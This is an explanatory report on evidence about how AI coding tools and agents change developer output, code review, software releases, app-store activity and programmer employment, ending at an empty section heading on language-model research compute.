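The researcher treats these figures as a rough upper limit. The model usually estimated longer times than people did for the same work. In a sample of eight pull requests, about three and a half were work that the staff member would not have done without AI. The figures also cover only the part of the day that people spent with Claude Code. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and spends the other four in meetings does 20 hours of work in an eight-hour day, 2.5 times the usual amount.

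From February to April 2026, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Respondents estimated that the gain in value was 1.3 times in March 2025 and expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027.

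The first trial is the main reason for doubting these answers. Respondents remembered a figure of 1.3 times for March 2025, which is close to what the trial's participants believed at that time, although measurement showed a slowdown. METR's staff, who knew about that result, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The sample was also unrepresentative, because only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied.

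Self-reported gains have continued to rise. In informal polls at Anthropic in October 2026, staff estimated gains of up to 12 times from the company's newest internal model. METR, which was reviewing the company's data, treated the answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People had put little effort into their answers, and individual gains do not necessarily speed up the company as a whole.

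To avoid relying on self-reports, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the amount of code merged to estimate how much AI raises a researcher's output. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that coding had taken half of a researcher's time before AI, that AI did not help with the other half, and that the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work was 1. Eight times the code would then multiply a researcher's output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa lowered this to about 2.5 because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. This is a personal estimate, and others at METR disagree with it.

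The calculation depends on a line of code being worth as much as before AI, and the first trial gives a reason to doubt that. Ten of its developers completed both tasks that allowed AI and tasks that didn't, and they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. If Anthropic's code were 1.83 times as long, the middle estimate, the eightfold rise would shrink to about 4.4 times, and Kwa's estimate of the gain would fall to about twice the output.

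## GitHub developers, from lines of code to released software

When few programmers will work without AI, researchers can still compare people who adopt a tool with similar people from before it spread. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) did this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data from 2022 to 2026 on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They followed output from lines of code to releases to find out how much of the extra code reached the public. They didn't measure how much more the software could do or how efficiently it ran.

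It covers three generations of tools: GitHub Copilot's code completion in 2022, interactive agents that edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents that take a task and return a pull request. The researchers treated Claude Code and Copilot's agent mode as interactive, and OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's separate Copilot coding agent as autonomous, although some of these tools can work either way. Microsoft supplied confidential records of who used Copilot and when. Other tools leave public traces, such as the CLAUDE.md file that Claude Code reads for instructions.

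### A comparison group from the year before

Simple before-and-after comparisons can give opposite results because some projects adopt a tool just as they get going and others after their busiest period. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that ten projects made 270 commits in total before adopting an agent called OpenHands and 1,841 afterwards, but warns against treating this as the agent's effect. In *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), average monthly commits per project fell from 19.2 to 7.7 after projects adopted AI.

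Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who never adopted any of the tools. Candidates had opened a pull request on the same calendar date one year earlier, or in the same week for tools with only subscription or usage records. From these candidates, the researchers chose the one whose commit count over the previous 11 weeks was closest to the adopter's.

The researchers took the comparison group from a year earlier for two reasons. By 2025 many developers were using AI privately, so a comparison group from that year would have included some of them and made the tools look less useful. Developers who still avoided AI in 2025 may also have been less active for other reasons, which would have made the tools look more useful. The researchers required a pull request on the same date because developers tend to try new tools when they are busy, and busy developers write more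 code with or without a new tool.

The researchers then expressed each person's weekly output as a percentage of that person's average before adoption, and subtracted the match's change from the adopter's. If an adopter went from 10 commits a week to 22 while the match went from 10 to 11, the effect would be 110 per cent. Their main figures cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, because output jumps in the first few weeks while people experiment.

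### Smaller gains at each stage

The table shows the estimated rise in weekly output. The last column is for Docker, a tool that packages a program with everything it needs to run. Docker involves no AI, and the researchers included it as a check on their method.

| Weekly output | Code completion | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum of all three | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% | 183% |
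| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% | 68% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% | 23% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% | 22% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% | 4% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% | 12% |

Together, the three generations of coding tools are associated with about 180 per cent more commits, but only about 50 per cent more projects and 30 per cent more releases. Interactive agents alone are associated with 741 per cent more lines of code, 65 per cent more pull requests and 20 per cent more releases.

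The researchers calculated the combined figures by adding effects from different groups of people, mainly 2022 adopters and 2025 adopters, and did not follow anyone through all three generations. The release figure has no separate effect for autonomous agents because these agents do not publish releases themselves. Any releases they made possible count towards the 20 per cent for interactive agents, since the interactive-agent group also includes the developers who adopted autonomous agents.

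These averages count every developer equally, however little they write. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217 per cent among the least active quarter of developers, who had averaged 0.4 commits a week, and by 62 per cent among the most active quarter, who had averaged 20.7. Weighting the four quarters by their earlier output gives a rise of roughly 70 per cent in the group's total commits, compared with the 109 per cent average.

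The release figures need even more care, because they count how many of the projects a developer worked on in the past 12 weeks published at least one release in the current week. This includes releases by colleagues but leaves out any further releases from the same project that week. Developers who work on more projects will also score higher, even if no project releases more often. Since interactive agents came with 26 per cent more projects, this could account for the whole 20 per cent rise in releases.

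The release estimates cover only the roughly 12 per cent of agent adopters who had any releases before adoption. They leave out anyone who published a first program thanks to an agent, which could make the estimated effect too small. The developers they do cover are also probably more active than most, and active developers gained less at every earlier stage where the researchers split them by activity. Part of the drop in the effect from commits to releases may therefore come from comparing different people.

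The effect on releases also varied between tools. It was 38 per cent for GitHub's autonomous agent, 29 per cent for Claude Code, and close to zero for Codex and Copilot's agent mode. The study can't separate differences between the tools from differences between the people who chose them.

### Did the tools cause the gains?

Before adoption, the output of adopters and their matches moved in parallel at every stage, as expected if the matching worked. But people may still have adopted a tool because they were about to start something ambitious.

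The researchers also compared the 36 per cent rise they found for code completion in the GitHub data with the 26 per cent rise in a trial by Cui and colleagues, on which Demirer and Musolff had worked. But the trial's figure is for pull requests, which rose by only 11 per cent in the GitHub data. That is within the trial's wide margin of error, so the two studies are compatible, but they agree less closely than the first comparison suggests.

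Tools without AI provide a stricter check. After people subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid plan with no AI features, their commits jumped and then fell back to a level not clearly different from before. The rise after people adopted Docker settled at 23 per cent. Because Docker may itself help developers, the researchers treat its effect as an upper limit on what bursts of activity alone could explain. Subtracting it still leaves an increase of about 86 per cent in commits with interactive agents.

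Code completion does much worse on this check. Docker came with larger rises than code completion in files, pull requests and releases, and with nearly as large a rise in lines of code. The study is therefore weak evidence that code completion led to more releases. Releases rose by 20 per cent with interactive agents and 12 per cent with Docker, a difference that could be due to chance given the uncertainty in both figures. There is strong evidence that agents increase the amount of code, but only moderate evidence that they increase the number of releases.

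Better models also seem to have made a difference. Among developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the tool's effect on commits declined and then levelled off during most of 2025, but rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 that November. The group stayed the same, so a change in who was using the tool cannot explain the rise. The pattern may not have continued. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) compared public pull requests made with Claude Code across five model upgrades in 2026 and found no increase in the work done.

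### A chain of stages that need people

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model of software production as a chain: lines of code make up files, files make up commits, and so on up to releases. Each stage combines output from the stage below with effort at that stage, such as checking the code or deciding whether a version is ready to publish. If the supply from below grows and the effort stays the same, output grows by this factor:

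G = [w × A^ρ + (1 − w)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

A is the factor by which the supply from below has grown. The weight w shows how much the stage depends on that supply. At the starting point, a 1 per cent increase in the supply raises output by about w per cent. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between the supply from below and the effort at the stage, which the researchers estimate at about 0.25, making ρ equal to −3.

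Suppose the two inputs have equal weight, so w is 0.5. If AI doubles the amount of code, A^ρ is 2^(−3), or 0.125. The bracket is then 0.5625, and G is about 1.21, a gain of 21 per cent. With ten times the code, the gain is just under 26 per cent. With unlimited code, A^ρ falls to zero and only the 0.5 for human effort remains in the bracket, so G is 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26, and output can't rise by more than 26 per cent while human effort stays fixed.

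The ceiling on output depends heavily on σ. With equal weights, unlimited code would double output if σ were 0.5 and multiply it by eight if σ were 0.75. If σ were 1 or above, there would be no ceiling.

Under the formula, with equal weights and no AI, 1 per cent more human effort at a stage raises its output by about 0.5 per cent. Once code is practically unlimited, the same increase in effort raises output by 1 per cent. If the model is right, a tool that only writes code makes the people who check and release that code more important. Brooks's argument about coordination still applies to adding more of them to a single project.

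### How the researchers estimated the elasticity

Code completion is the clearest case because it directly helps only with writing lines. Demirer and colleagues therefore fitted a single pair of values for w and σ to its effects at all the later stages, and found about 0.75 and 0.25. With these values and 228 per cent more lines, the formula predicts 54 per cent more files (51 per cent measured), 30 per cent more commits (36), 19 per cent more pull requests (11), 13 per cent more projects (14) and 9 per cent more releases (10).

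With these values, even unlimited lines of code would raise releases by only about 9 per cent. Releases rose by 20 per cent with interactive agents, so in the model these agents must also help at later stages. The measured rises in files, commits and pull requests also exceed what the formula predicts for a tool that only writes lines. Autonomous agents raised pull requests by more than commits, which is consistent with their opening pull requests themselves. The limit on the rise in releases therefore increases as tools take over more of the stages between writing code and releasing software.

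The estimate of σ is only suggestive, and the researchers call the model highly stylised. They fitted two parameters to five numbers and assumed that both parameters were the same at every stage. The low value of σ comes largely from the steep drop between lines and files, and longer code alone would produce the same drop. The researchers reply that code completion leaves the developer to accept or reject each suggestion, and that longer code would not inflate commits or releases. But Docker, which writes no code, also shows a steep drop, from 183 per cent for lines to 68 per cent for files. Some of the pattern may therefore come from how lines behave as a measure rather than from a shortage of human effort.

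The formula also assumes that people don't move their time between stages. A developer who saves ten hours of typing can spend them reviewing, and an employer can hire reviewers. Either would lift output above the ceiling. In Eastwood's article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer recommends smaller teams, with more people merging, releasing and maintaining software.

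In a blog review also titled *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), a computer scientist objects that software development is not a conveyor belt, since a single commit often changes fifty files. The reviewer replaces the chain with Amdahl's law, treating the rise in commits as the speed-up of the affected work and the rise in releases as the speed-up of the whole. By this calculation, AI affects 35 per cent of the work with code completion, 32 per cent with interactive agents and 36 per cent with all the tools together. A share of 35 per cent would limit the total gain to about 54 per cent, however fast the coding became.

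The review finds this plausible because developers typically report spending 20 to 40 per cent of their week writing code. But the three results are less consistent than they look, because the last one uses a release figure that doesn't include a separate contribution from autonomous agents. A share calculated from the tools of 2022 to 2025 is also weak evidence about agents that can test, review and publish.

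### More apps, but no more use

A release on GitHub may have no users, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at four places where people get software. New apps in Apple's App Store numbered 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025 and reached about 100,000 a month by April 2026. On Google Play, new apps fell from more than 120,000 a month in mid-2020 to about 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, although that growth began before coding agents were common. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, showed no acceleration.

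Total use of new apps did not rise. The researchers added up use of each month's new apps over their first three months, counting downloads for Android and Chrome and ratings for Apple, which does not publish downloads. The totals were roughly stable for Apple and Android and continued to fall for Chrome.

The share of new apps that hardly anyone used also grew. On Apple's store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent during 2025. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 per cent, and the share of Android apps with 100 downloads or fewer rose by a smaller amount.

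Many of the extra apps may be poor, because AI reduces the work needed to publish an app but someone still has to test it, polish it and find out what users want. Or the apps may be as good as earlier ones but slow to find users, because people have limited attention and search rankings favour apps that are already popular. Skilled developers could fix the first problem but not the second, so their value depends partly on which explanation is right. Demirer and colleagues cannot distinguish between these explanations, and agents had been in wide use for barely a year when their data ended.

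The researchers also consider whether the extra apps could help people find something that suits them better, even if total use stays flat. They reject this because the share of apps with almost no audience went up. That argument is too strong, because the number of apps with an audience can grow even as their share falls. On Apple's store, the share with at least ten ratings fell from about 21 to 14 per cent, so the number of such apps would have grown if new apps rose by more than half. The monthly number of new apps had at least doubled by April 2026, so more apps than before may be finding a small audience, though the flat total use gives no sign of a large benefit.

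### Company software and quality

The GitHub data cover only public projects, while companies keep most of their software private. Demirer and colleagues used GitHub's internal records for November 2025 and found that public traces identified only 24 per cent of the people who used autonomous agents. Among these identified users, 73 per cent of agent use was public. The estimates therefore describe their work fairly well, but provide little information about the three quarters who used agents only in private projects.

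Some evidence suggests that the pattern extends beyond public projects. CircleCI has data on 28 million runs of its service, which automatically builds and tests code for software teams. According to O'Reilly, the data show a lot of activity on the separate copies where developers try out changes, but flat or declining activity on the main version.

A larger gap is that the study doesn't directly measure whether the code works well or is easy to maintain. It has only the ratings and downloads of finished apps.

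Two of the three researchers are paid consultants to Microsoft, which supplied the Copilot data and sells the tool. The results do not obviously favour the company. Copilot's agent mode had smaller effects than Claude Code at every stage, and the main finding is that large gains in coding lead to much smaller gains in released software.

### Projects where the early gains faded

Studies that follow projects instead of people give a less favourable picture. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. The study dated adoption from the first appearance of Cursor's instruction files. Adopting projects added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months.

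The damage to quality that Borg and colleagues describe lasted longer than the early gain in speed, with 30 per cent more warnings and a 41 per cent rise in complexity. Further statistical analysis linked both increases to slower work later, so He and colleagues argue that Cursor users' early speed contributed to the slowdown. The gain may also have faded partly because the novelty wore off, since Demirer and colleagues saw a similar burst of experimentation in the first weeks after adoption.

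Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, applied almost the same method to projects that adopted coding agents, mostly in mid-2025. They separated 401 projects in which agents were the first visible AI tool from 117 that had already used an AI code editor. In the first group, commits rose by 36 per cent and lines added by 77 per cent. In the second, commits rose by 3 per cent and lines added fell by 6 per cent, and neither change is distinguishable from zero. Commits in the second group were 16 to 28 per cent higher for the first few months, but about 35 per cent lower by the sixth.

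Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the first AI tool brings most of the gain, but the two groups also differed in other ways. The projects that already used AI editors were larger and more popular, with a median of 740 pull requests against 122, so they probably had more people checking each change. There were also few of them, and the researchers had only 73 projects to compare them with. The estimate for their commits is compatible with anything from a fall of about 14 per cent to a rise of about 23 per cent.

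The study included only projects with at least ten pull requests from agents, so it left out projects that tried an agent and soon gave up. This probably makes the gains in both groups look larger than an average adopter could expect.

These results may be consistent with the lasting gains that Demirer and colleagues found for individual developers. Adopters of interactive agents worked on 26 per cent more projects, so a person can keep producing more while each project returns to its old pace. The tools also differ, because most of the Cursor projects adopted Cursor before the stronger agents of late 2025 existed.

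Both project studies found that code became harder to maintain. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that warnings rose by about 18 per cent and complexity by about 39 per cent, whether or not the project had used AI before. But among projects that already used AI editors, complexity was higher than in the comparison group two months before the agents arrived, so agents cannot explain all of the difference. *From Conversation to Contribution* found no broad decline in quality after projects adopted AI, though it had no comparison group of projects without AI. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) links instruction files for AI tools, stored alongside a project's code, to a smaller loss of quality after the project adopts an agent.

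## Coding agents inside companies, and the supply of skilled staff

Two 2026 studies used companies' internal records, which include the private code missing from GitHub's public data. At Microsoft, engineers who took up coding agents merged about 24 per cent more pull requests than researchers estimated they would have otherwise. Across more than 700 software companies, agents brought a similar rise in pull requests but no measurable rise in finished features. Neither study measured how efficiently the software runs.

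### Microsoft's command-line agents

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Programmers type instructions to both in a text window called the command line, and the agents then run commands with only partial supervision. Use at Microsoft took off around 5 January 2026, and the researchers tracked it until 29 April.

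The study covers tens of thousands of engineers, but the 24 per cent comes only from those who used at least one of the agents between 5 and 11 January and had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week period before the rollout. They were early and active users, so the average engineer might gain less.

Microsoft did not choose at random who used the agents, so the researchers had to estimate what the adopters would have done without them. They took a sample of engineers who created pull requests but never used either agent, split it at random into ten groups, and calculated each group's average daily output. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the relationship between the adopters' output and that of the ten groups over the 461 days before the rollout. They then used the model and the ten groups' output after 5 January to forecast what the adopters would have merged. The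 adopters merged 24.0 per cent more than forecast, with a 95 per cent interval from 14.5 to 33.7 per cent.

This method removes anything that affects both adopters and non-adopters, such as holidays and company-wide deadlines. As a check, the researchers tested a false rollout date, 6 October 2025, and found a difference of −1.1 per cent, with an interval from −10.6 to 8.6 per cent. The method doesn't seem to find gains where there are none, but it can't rule out that some engineers picked up an agent in January because they had a busy project ahead.

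The gain was 29.4 per cent in February and 20.0 per cent in March and April. The intervals overlap so much that the drop could be due to chance. In the open-source projects that He and colleagues studied, the gain from Cursor disappeared after two months. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that the newer agents are better and that following people gives different results from following projects. Four months is too short to show whether the gain lasts.

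Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, with code completion, chat and an agent mode, so the 24 per cent gain came on top of whatever those tools had contributed. An engineer who had also gained 26 per cent from code completion, as in the combined trials by Cui and colleagues, would have a total gain of about 56 per cent, but nobody measured both gains in the same engineers.

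### Which engineers gained most

The researchers also compared each engineer's weeks with and without an agent. Engineers merged 15 per cent more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50 per cent more when they used one on at least five. This comparison controls for differences between people, but an engineer may use an agent most in a week full of small, easy tasks, so the researchers treat the pattern as an association.

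With three days of use, mid-level engineers merged about 21 per cent more pull requests, while engineers below that level and managers above it gained more. The newest and longest-serving staff also gained more than those in between. The gain was especially large among people with less than a year at Microsoft, but new staff merge more code anyway as they settle in. The researchers excluded anyone with under six months' service, which may not have fully removed this effect.

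Junior engineers' odds of trying Copilot CLI, a coding agent, were 13 to 14 per cent lower than those of mid-level engineers. Colleagues' use of the tool was a much stronger predictor than rank. If more than a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager already used it, an engineer's odds of trying it were about three times as high as if none did. Persuasion by colleagues may not explain this difference, because people who work near each other also tend to be alike.

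All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub, the maker of Copilot CLI. Their results favour that product. Engineers merged 24.9 per cent more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI and 11.4 per cent more in weeks when they used Claude Code. This surprised the researchers, because developers elsewhere generally preferred Claude Code for this kind of work. They suggest that engineers used the two tools for different tasks, or that Microsoft had adapted its own tool better to how its staff work. Because engineers were not randomly assigned a tool, the comparison is weak evidence about which is better.

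The study did not weigh the gain against the cost of running the agents. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a Fortune report on a Meta employee who used 281 billion tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) in 30 days, which would cost about $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens.

### More code, but no more features

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University studied many companies using records from Jellyfish, a firm that sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, the data include 300 million work events, such as commits and pull requests, and cover more than 700,000 employees at over 700 companies from 2021 to March 2026. Some summaries give smaller numbers because they describe an earlier version of the study, which Jellyfish said covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies.

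Chen and Stratton worked out when each company introduced code-completion assistants and when it introduced agents. They then used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change in output at companies that had just adopted a tool with the change over the same period at other companies.

| Measure | Change after agents arrived |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% |
| Commits | +20% |
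| Pull requests | +23% |
| Average time from submitting a pull request to merging it | +49% (from 7.03 to 10.48 days) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% |
| Share of pull requests that reviewers returned for changes | nearly doubled |
| Share of employees who review code | +14% |
| Finished tasks and features | no significant change |
| Total employment | no significant change |

The researchers measured finished work using companies' records in planning software such as Jira, where an "issue" is usually a single task and an "epic" is a major feature made up of many tasks. Companies did not close issues or epics any faster after agents arrived. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* adds that the tasks had not become larger or more complex, so companies were not simply finishing the same number of bigger features.

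By the end of the period, 95 per cent of the companies had adopted agents, so few were left for comparison and the estimates depend on differences in when companies adopted. Early adopters may have been heading for faster growth anyway. A company average also mixes heavy users with people who never opened the tool, which helps to explain why lines of code rose by 30 per cent at these companies and by 741 per cent among GitHub developers who took up interactive agents. The finding of "no significant change" in finished features doesn't rule out a rise of a few per cent.

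### Why a merged pull request is not a finished feature

The two studies found similar increases in pull requests. Microsoft's adopters merged 24 per cent more, and Chen and Stratton's companies produced 23 per cent more. Murphy-Hill and colleagues did not measure features, so the studies would conflict only if every pull request brought a feature closer to completion.

Engineers often use agents for jobs they would once have skipped. One Microsoft engineer split a huge collection of tests into five files, and others wrote documentation, prototypes and tools for their teams. Such work can produce many pull requests without adding any features, and much of it may never appear in the planning software because nobody had scheduled it. Jellyfish suggests that many companies also keep agents away from important features and give them low-risk work such as old bugs. This would explain the flat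 number of epics better than the flat number of issues, since companies normally record bugs as issues.

Chen and Stratton emphasise code review most, writing that "code review becomes the bottleneck" (quoted in TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*). The average number of pull requests waiting equals the number that arrive each day multiplied by the average wait in days. A company that received 100 a day and merged them after an average of 7.03 days would have about 703 waiting. If it received 123 a day and merged them after 10.48 days, it would have about 1,289, or 83 per cent more.

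Longer waits for code review can reduce the number of features a company finishes only if the queue keeps growing or if reviewing takes time from other work that features need. If every change arrives three and a half days later, each feature is late, but the company still completes as many per month as before. The rise in the share of staff who review code is a sign that reviewing is taking time from other work. Features also depend on deciding what to build, agreeing on a design and coordinating teams, which a coding agent may not speed up at all. The evidence that agents lengthened reviews is therefore stronger than the evidence that longer reviews explain the missing features.

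Data from elsewhere show a similar pattern for review but not for finished work. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data on more than 10,000 developers from Faros AI, another firm that sells engineering analytics. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 per cent more pull requests and took 91 per cent longer to review them. They also completed 21 per cent more tasks, but their companies did not release software more often or more reliably. These teams may differ from others in many ways, so the tools did not necessarily cause these differences.

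Some companies set targets for the number of merged pull requests, which makes that number a worse measure of productivity. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) is a case study of a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told them to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. An engineer could meet that target by splitting every change in two. The company's code grew from about 4 million lines in 2024 to 6.5 million in 2026, and its engineers have to maintain all of it.

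### The work left for skilled people

More code means more for people to check, even when AI helps. TecnoAndroid reports that 80 per cent of the companies used some form of AI review by March 2026, and that AI wrote 23.3 per cent of review comments. With 23 per cent more pull requests and 35 per cent more comments on each, total comments would be about 66 per cent higher. If AI wrote 23.3 per cent of them, and none before agents arrived, people would still be writing about 27 per cent more comments than before, or about 12 per cent more per reviewer, as there were 14 per cent more reviewers. This calculation is rough because the figures for comments and AI's share cover different periods.

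Reviewing an agent's code also takes skill. Osmani, a software engineer, argues in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that the hard part of the job has moved from writing code to deciding whether to trust it. How much this matters depends on the project, since a person with no users can accept more mistakes than a team that maintains a ten-year-old application. Scientific American reports that some open-source projects are receiving more poor AI-generated submissions, which take up their core developers' time.

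In a GitLab survey of 1,528 professionals, 85 per cent agreed that AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it, according to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*. GitLab sells software for those later stages, so it has an interest in the answer. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* reports that releases rose much less than code did, which is more independent support for the same idea.

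A senior engineer at Microsoft said that an assignment often needed five to ten rounds of clarification with an agent, each taking 10 to 15 minutes, and then more rounds to fix errors. The engineer used this time to review other people's code or attend meetings while the agent worked. Another senior employee thought agents suited experienced developers best, because they can break a job into pieces and judge whether each piece is right.

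If this is how companies work with agents, they need fewer hours of typing and more hours of judgement for the same amount of code. It is less clear whether they need more people overall. Chen and Stratton matched their data with LinkedIn profiles and found no significant change in total employment. Their paper *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?* describes two common predictions about the jobs. Optimists expect AI to take over routine coding and leave engineers with more creative and complex work. Critics expect companies to demand ever more code and turn software engineering into something like warehouse work.

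The need for reviewers may also be temporary. According to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026), Chen and Stratton expect the bottleneck to shrink substantially if AI-written code improves enough to need less checking, though their data showed no such improvement up to March 2026. Agents have improved considerably since then, and companies have had longer to learn which changes need careful reading.

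### Learning a new library with an assistant

Today's reviewers learned to judge code largely by writing it. If people who use AI learn less from their work, companies could have fewer good reviewers in future. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic tested part of this in a randomised trial that the company published in January 2026.

According to PPC Land, 52 software engineers wrote two small programs using Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once. None of them knew Trio beforehand. Half could ask an AI assistant built on GPT-4o, which could see their code and produce complete solutions. All of them then took a 14-question quiz that involved no code writing.

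Engineers with AI scored 50 per cent on average and those without it scored 67 per cent, a statistically significant difference. The gap was widest on debugging questions. Engineers without AI had run into about three errors each while working, compared with one for those with AI, and had to understand the library to fix them. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the other group in 25, a difference that could be due to chance. Some participants spent as long as 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

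Results seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants who let it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and scored 39 per cent. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 68 per cent, about the same as the engineers without AI. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood scored 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and participants were not randomly assigned to them. People who wanted to learn may have chosen to ask about concepts, and would perhaps have scored well with any method.

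The trial is good evidence that an assistant can reduce what people learn from an hour's work, but much weaker evidence about careers. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it could not show whether the AI group would have caught up later. Knowledge of how Trio works may also become less valuable if an agent can always supply it. But the widest gap between the groups was in finding errors, the skill people need to review an agent's code.

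### Entry-level jobs and enrolment

Companies may also be hiring fewer beginners. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) reviews data up to 2025 and finds little evidence that AI has reduced employment or wages across the economy. The effects it does find are concentrated in entry-level jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI, while senior employment has stayed largely stable. Programming is one of these occupations. Employers who hire only senior programmers save money now but don't train future ones.

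*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) uses US survey data on workers of all ages in jobs where programming is an important skill. Employment in these jobs has grown much more slowly since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, and the slowdown remained after the two Federal Reserve economists allowed for weak growth in the industries that employ programmers. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology puts the gap between actual growth and estimated growth without AI at about 3 percentage points a year. After three years, that would mean about 9 per cent fewer programmers than there would have been without AI. The method does not count self-employed people, so some of the missing employees may be running their own businesses.

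However, the number of programmers is still growing, and SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, reports that job advertisements for software developers have been rising. The slowdown began well before coding agents were common, when AI tools could only suggest code or answer questions, so agents cannot have started it, although they may have prolonged it.

Students seem to be more pessimistic. Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026, Business Standard reported, citing National Student Clearinghouse data. That is a steep fall for one year, because total enrolment covers several year groups. If the four year groups had been equal in size and no students had changed subject, the entering class would have to be about half the size of the class that had just graduated. More likely, some existing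 students also switched to other subjects.

The drop in student numbers will take years to reduce the number of experienced programmers. Most students who started in autumn 2026 would graduate around 2030 and need several more years to become senior. If companies still need people to judge code by then, the shortage could be severe, and training replacements would take just as long. Students who chose other subjects will have made the right choice if agents can check their own work by then.

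### The case that agents lower the skill needed

Many economists expect AI to make skill matter less. In *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, Rinehart (2026) told a US Senate committee that less experienced workers and lower performers tend to benefit most from AI, across several occupations. The International Center for Law & Economics calls this "skill compression", because it narrows the gap between the best and worst workers in the same job. Junior engineers at Microsoft gained more than their senior colleagues, as did newer staff in the company's earlier Copilot trial, which fits this view. If the view is right, a company short of experts could manage with beginners and good agents.

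A larger percentage gain for beginners does not necessarily let them replace experts. Suppose a junior engineer merges two pull requests a week and a senior engineer merges four. If the junior's output rose by 30 per cent and the senior's by 20 per cent, they would merge 2.6 and 4.8, and the gap would grow from 2 to 2.2. Pull request counts also exclude the reviewing and designing that take up much of a senior engineer's week. The case for lower skill requirements is stronger where people who could not program can now produce working software.

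An experiment at an IT services and consulting firm based in India could test that directly. Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, randomised 6,806 of the firm's employees and expected about 5,000 of them to attend. The group included 2,556 people in jobs such as sales and marketing, who typically had no programming skills. In August 2026, participants had seven hours to add features to a program whose code had never been public. Some had no AI, some had Copilot with a weaker model, and some had Copilot with both weaker and stronger models. The researchers gave AI to everyone without programming skills and will count their score without it as zero. Hidden automatic tests graded the code.

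Each participant received half of the tasks as precise written specifications and the other half as transcripts of interviews in which a non-technical colleague described what was needed in everyday language. This comparison bears directly on Brooks's argument that the hard part of software is working out exactly what it should do. The researchers predict that AI will help less with the interviews, and that people who know more about coding will gain more from AI, which is the opposite of skill compression.

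The trial's registration gives the design but no results. The most important comparison will be between people without programming skills who had the strongest AI and professional developers who had no AI. The researchers removed tasks that the best model could solve on its first attempt when given the written specification, so the experiment may understate how much ordinary work a beginner with an agent can now do. The tests check only whether the code works when it is submitted, not whether another programmer could safely change it a year later.

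## Language models: researchers or computing power

Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a new way to train a language model will work better, so they train one model with the change and one without it, and compare the results. These experiments can use a great deal of computing power. If a company's supply of computing power already limits how many ideas it can test, extra researchers may add little to its progress.

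AI companies spend heavily on this kind of testing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and other research. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. Running models for customers cost another $2.7 billion, which leaves about $2.9 billion for salaries and everything else.

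### Why efficiency gains grow with scale

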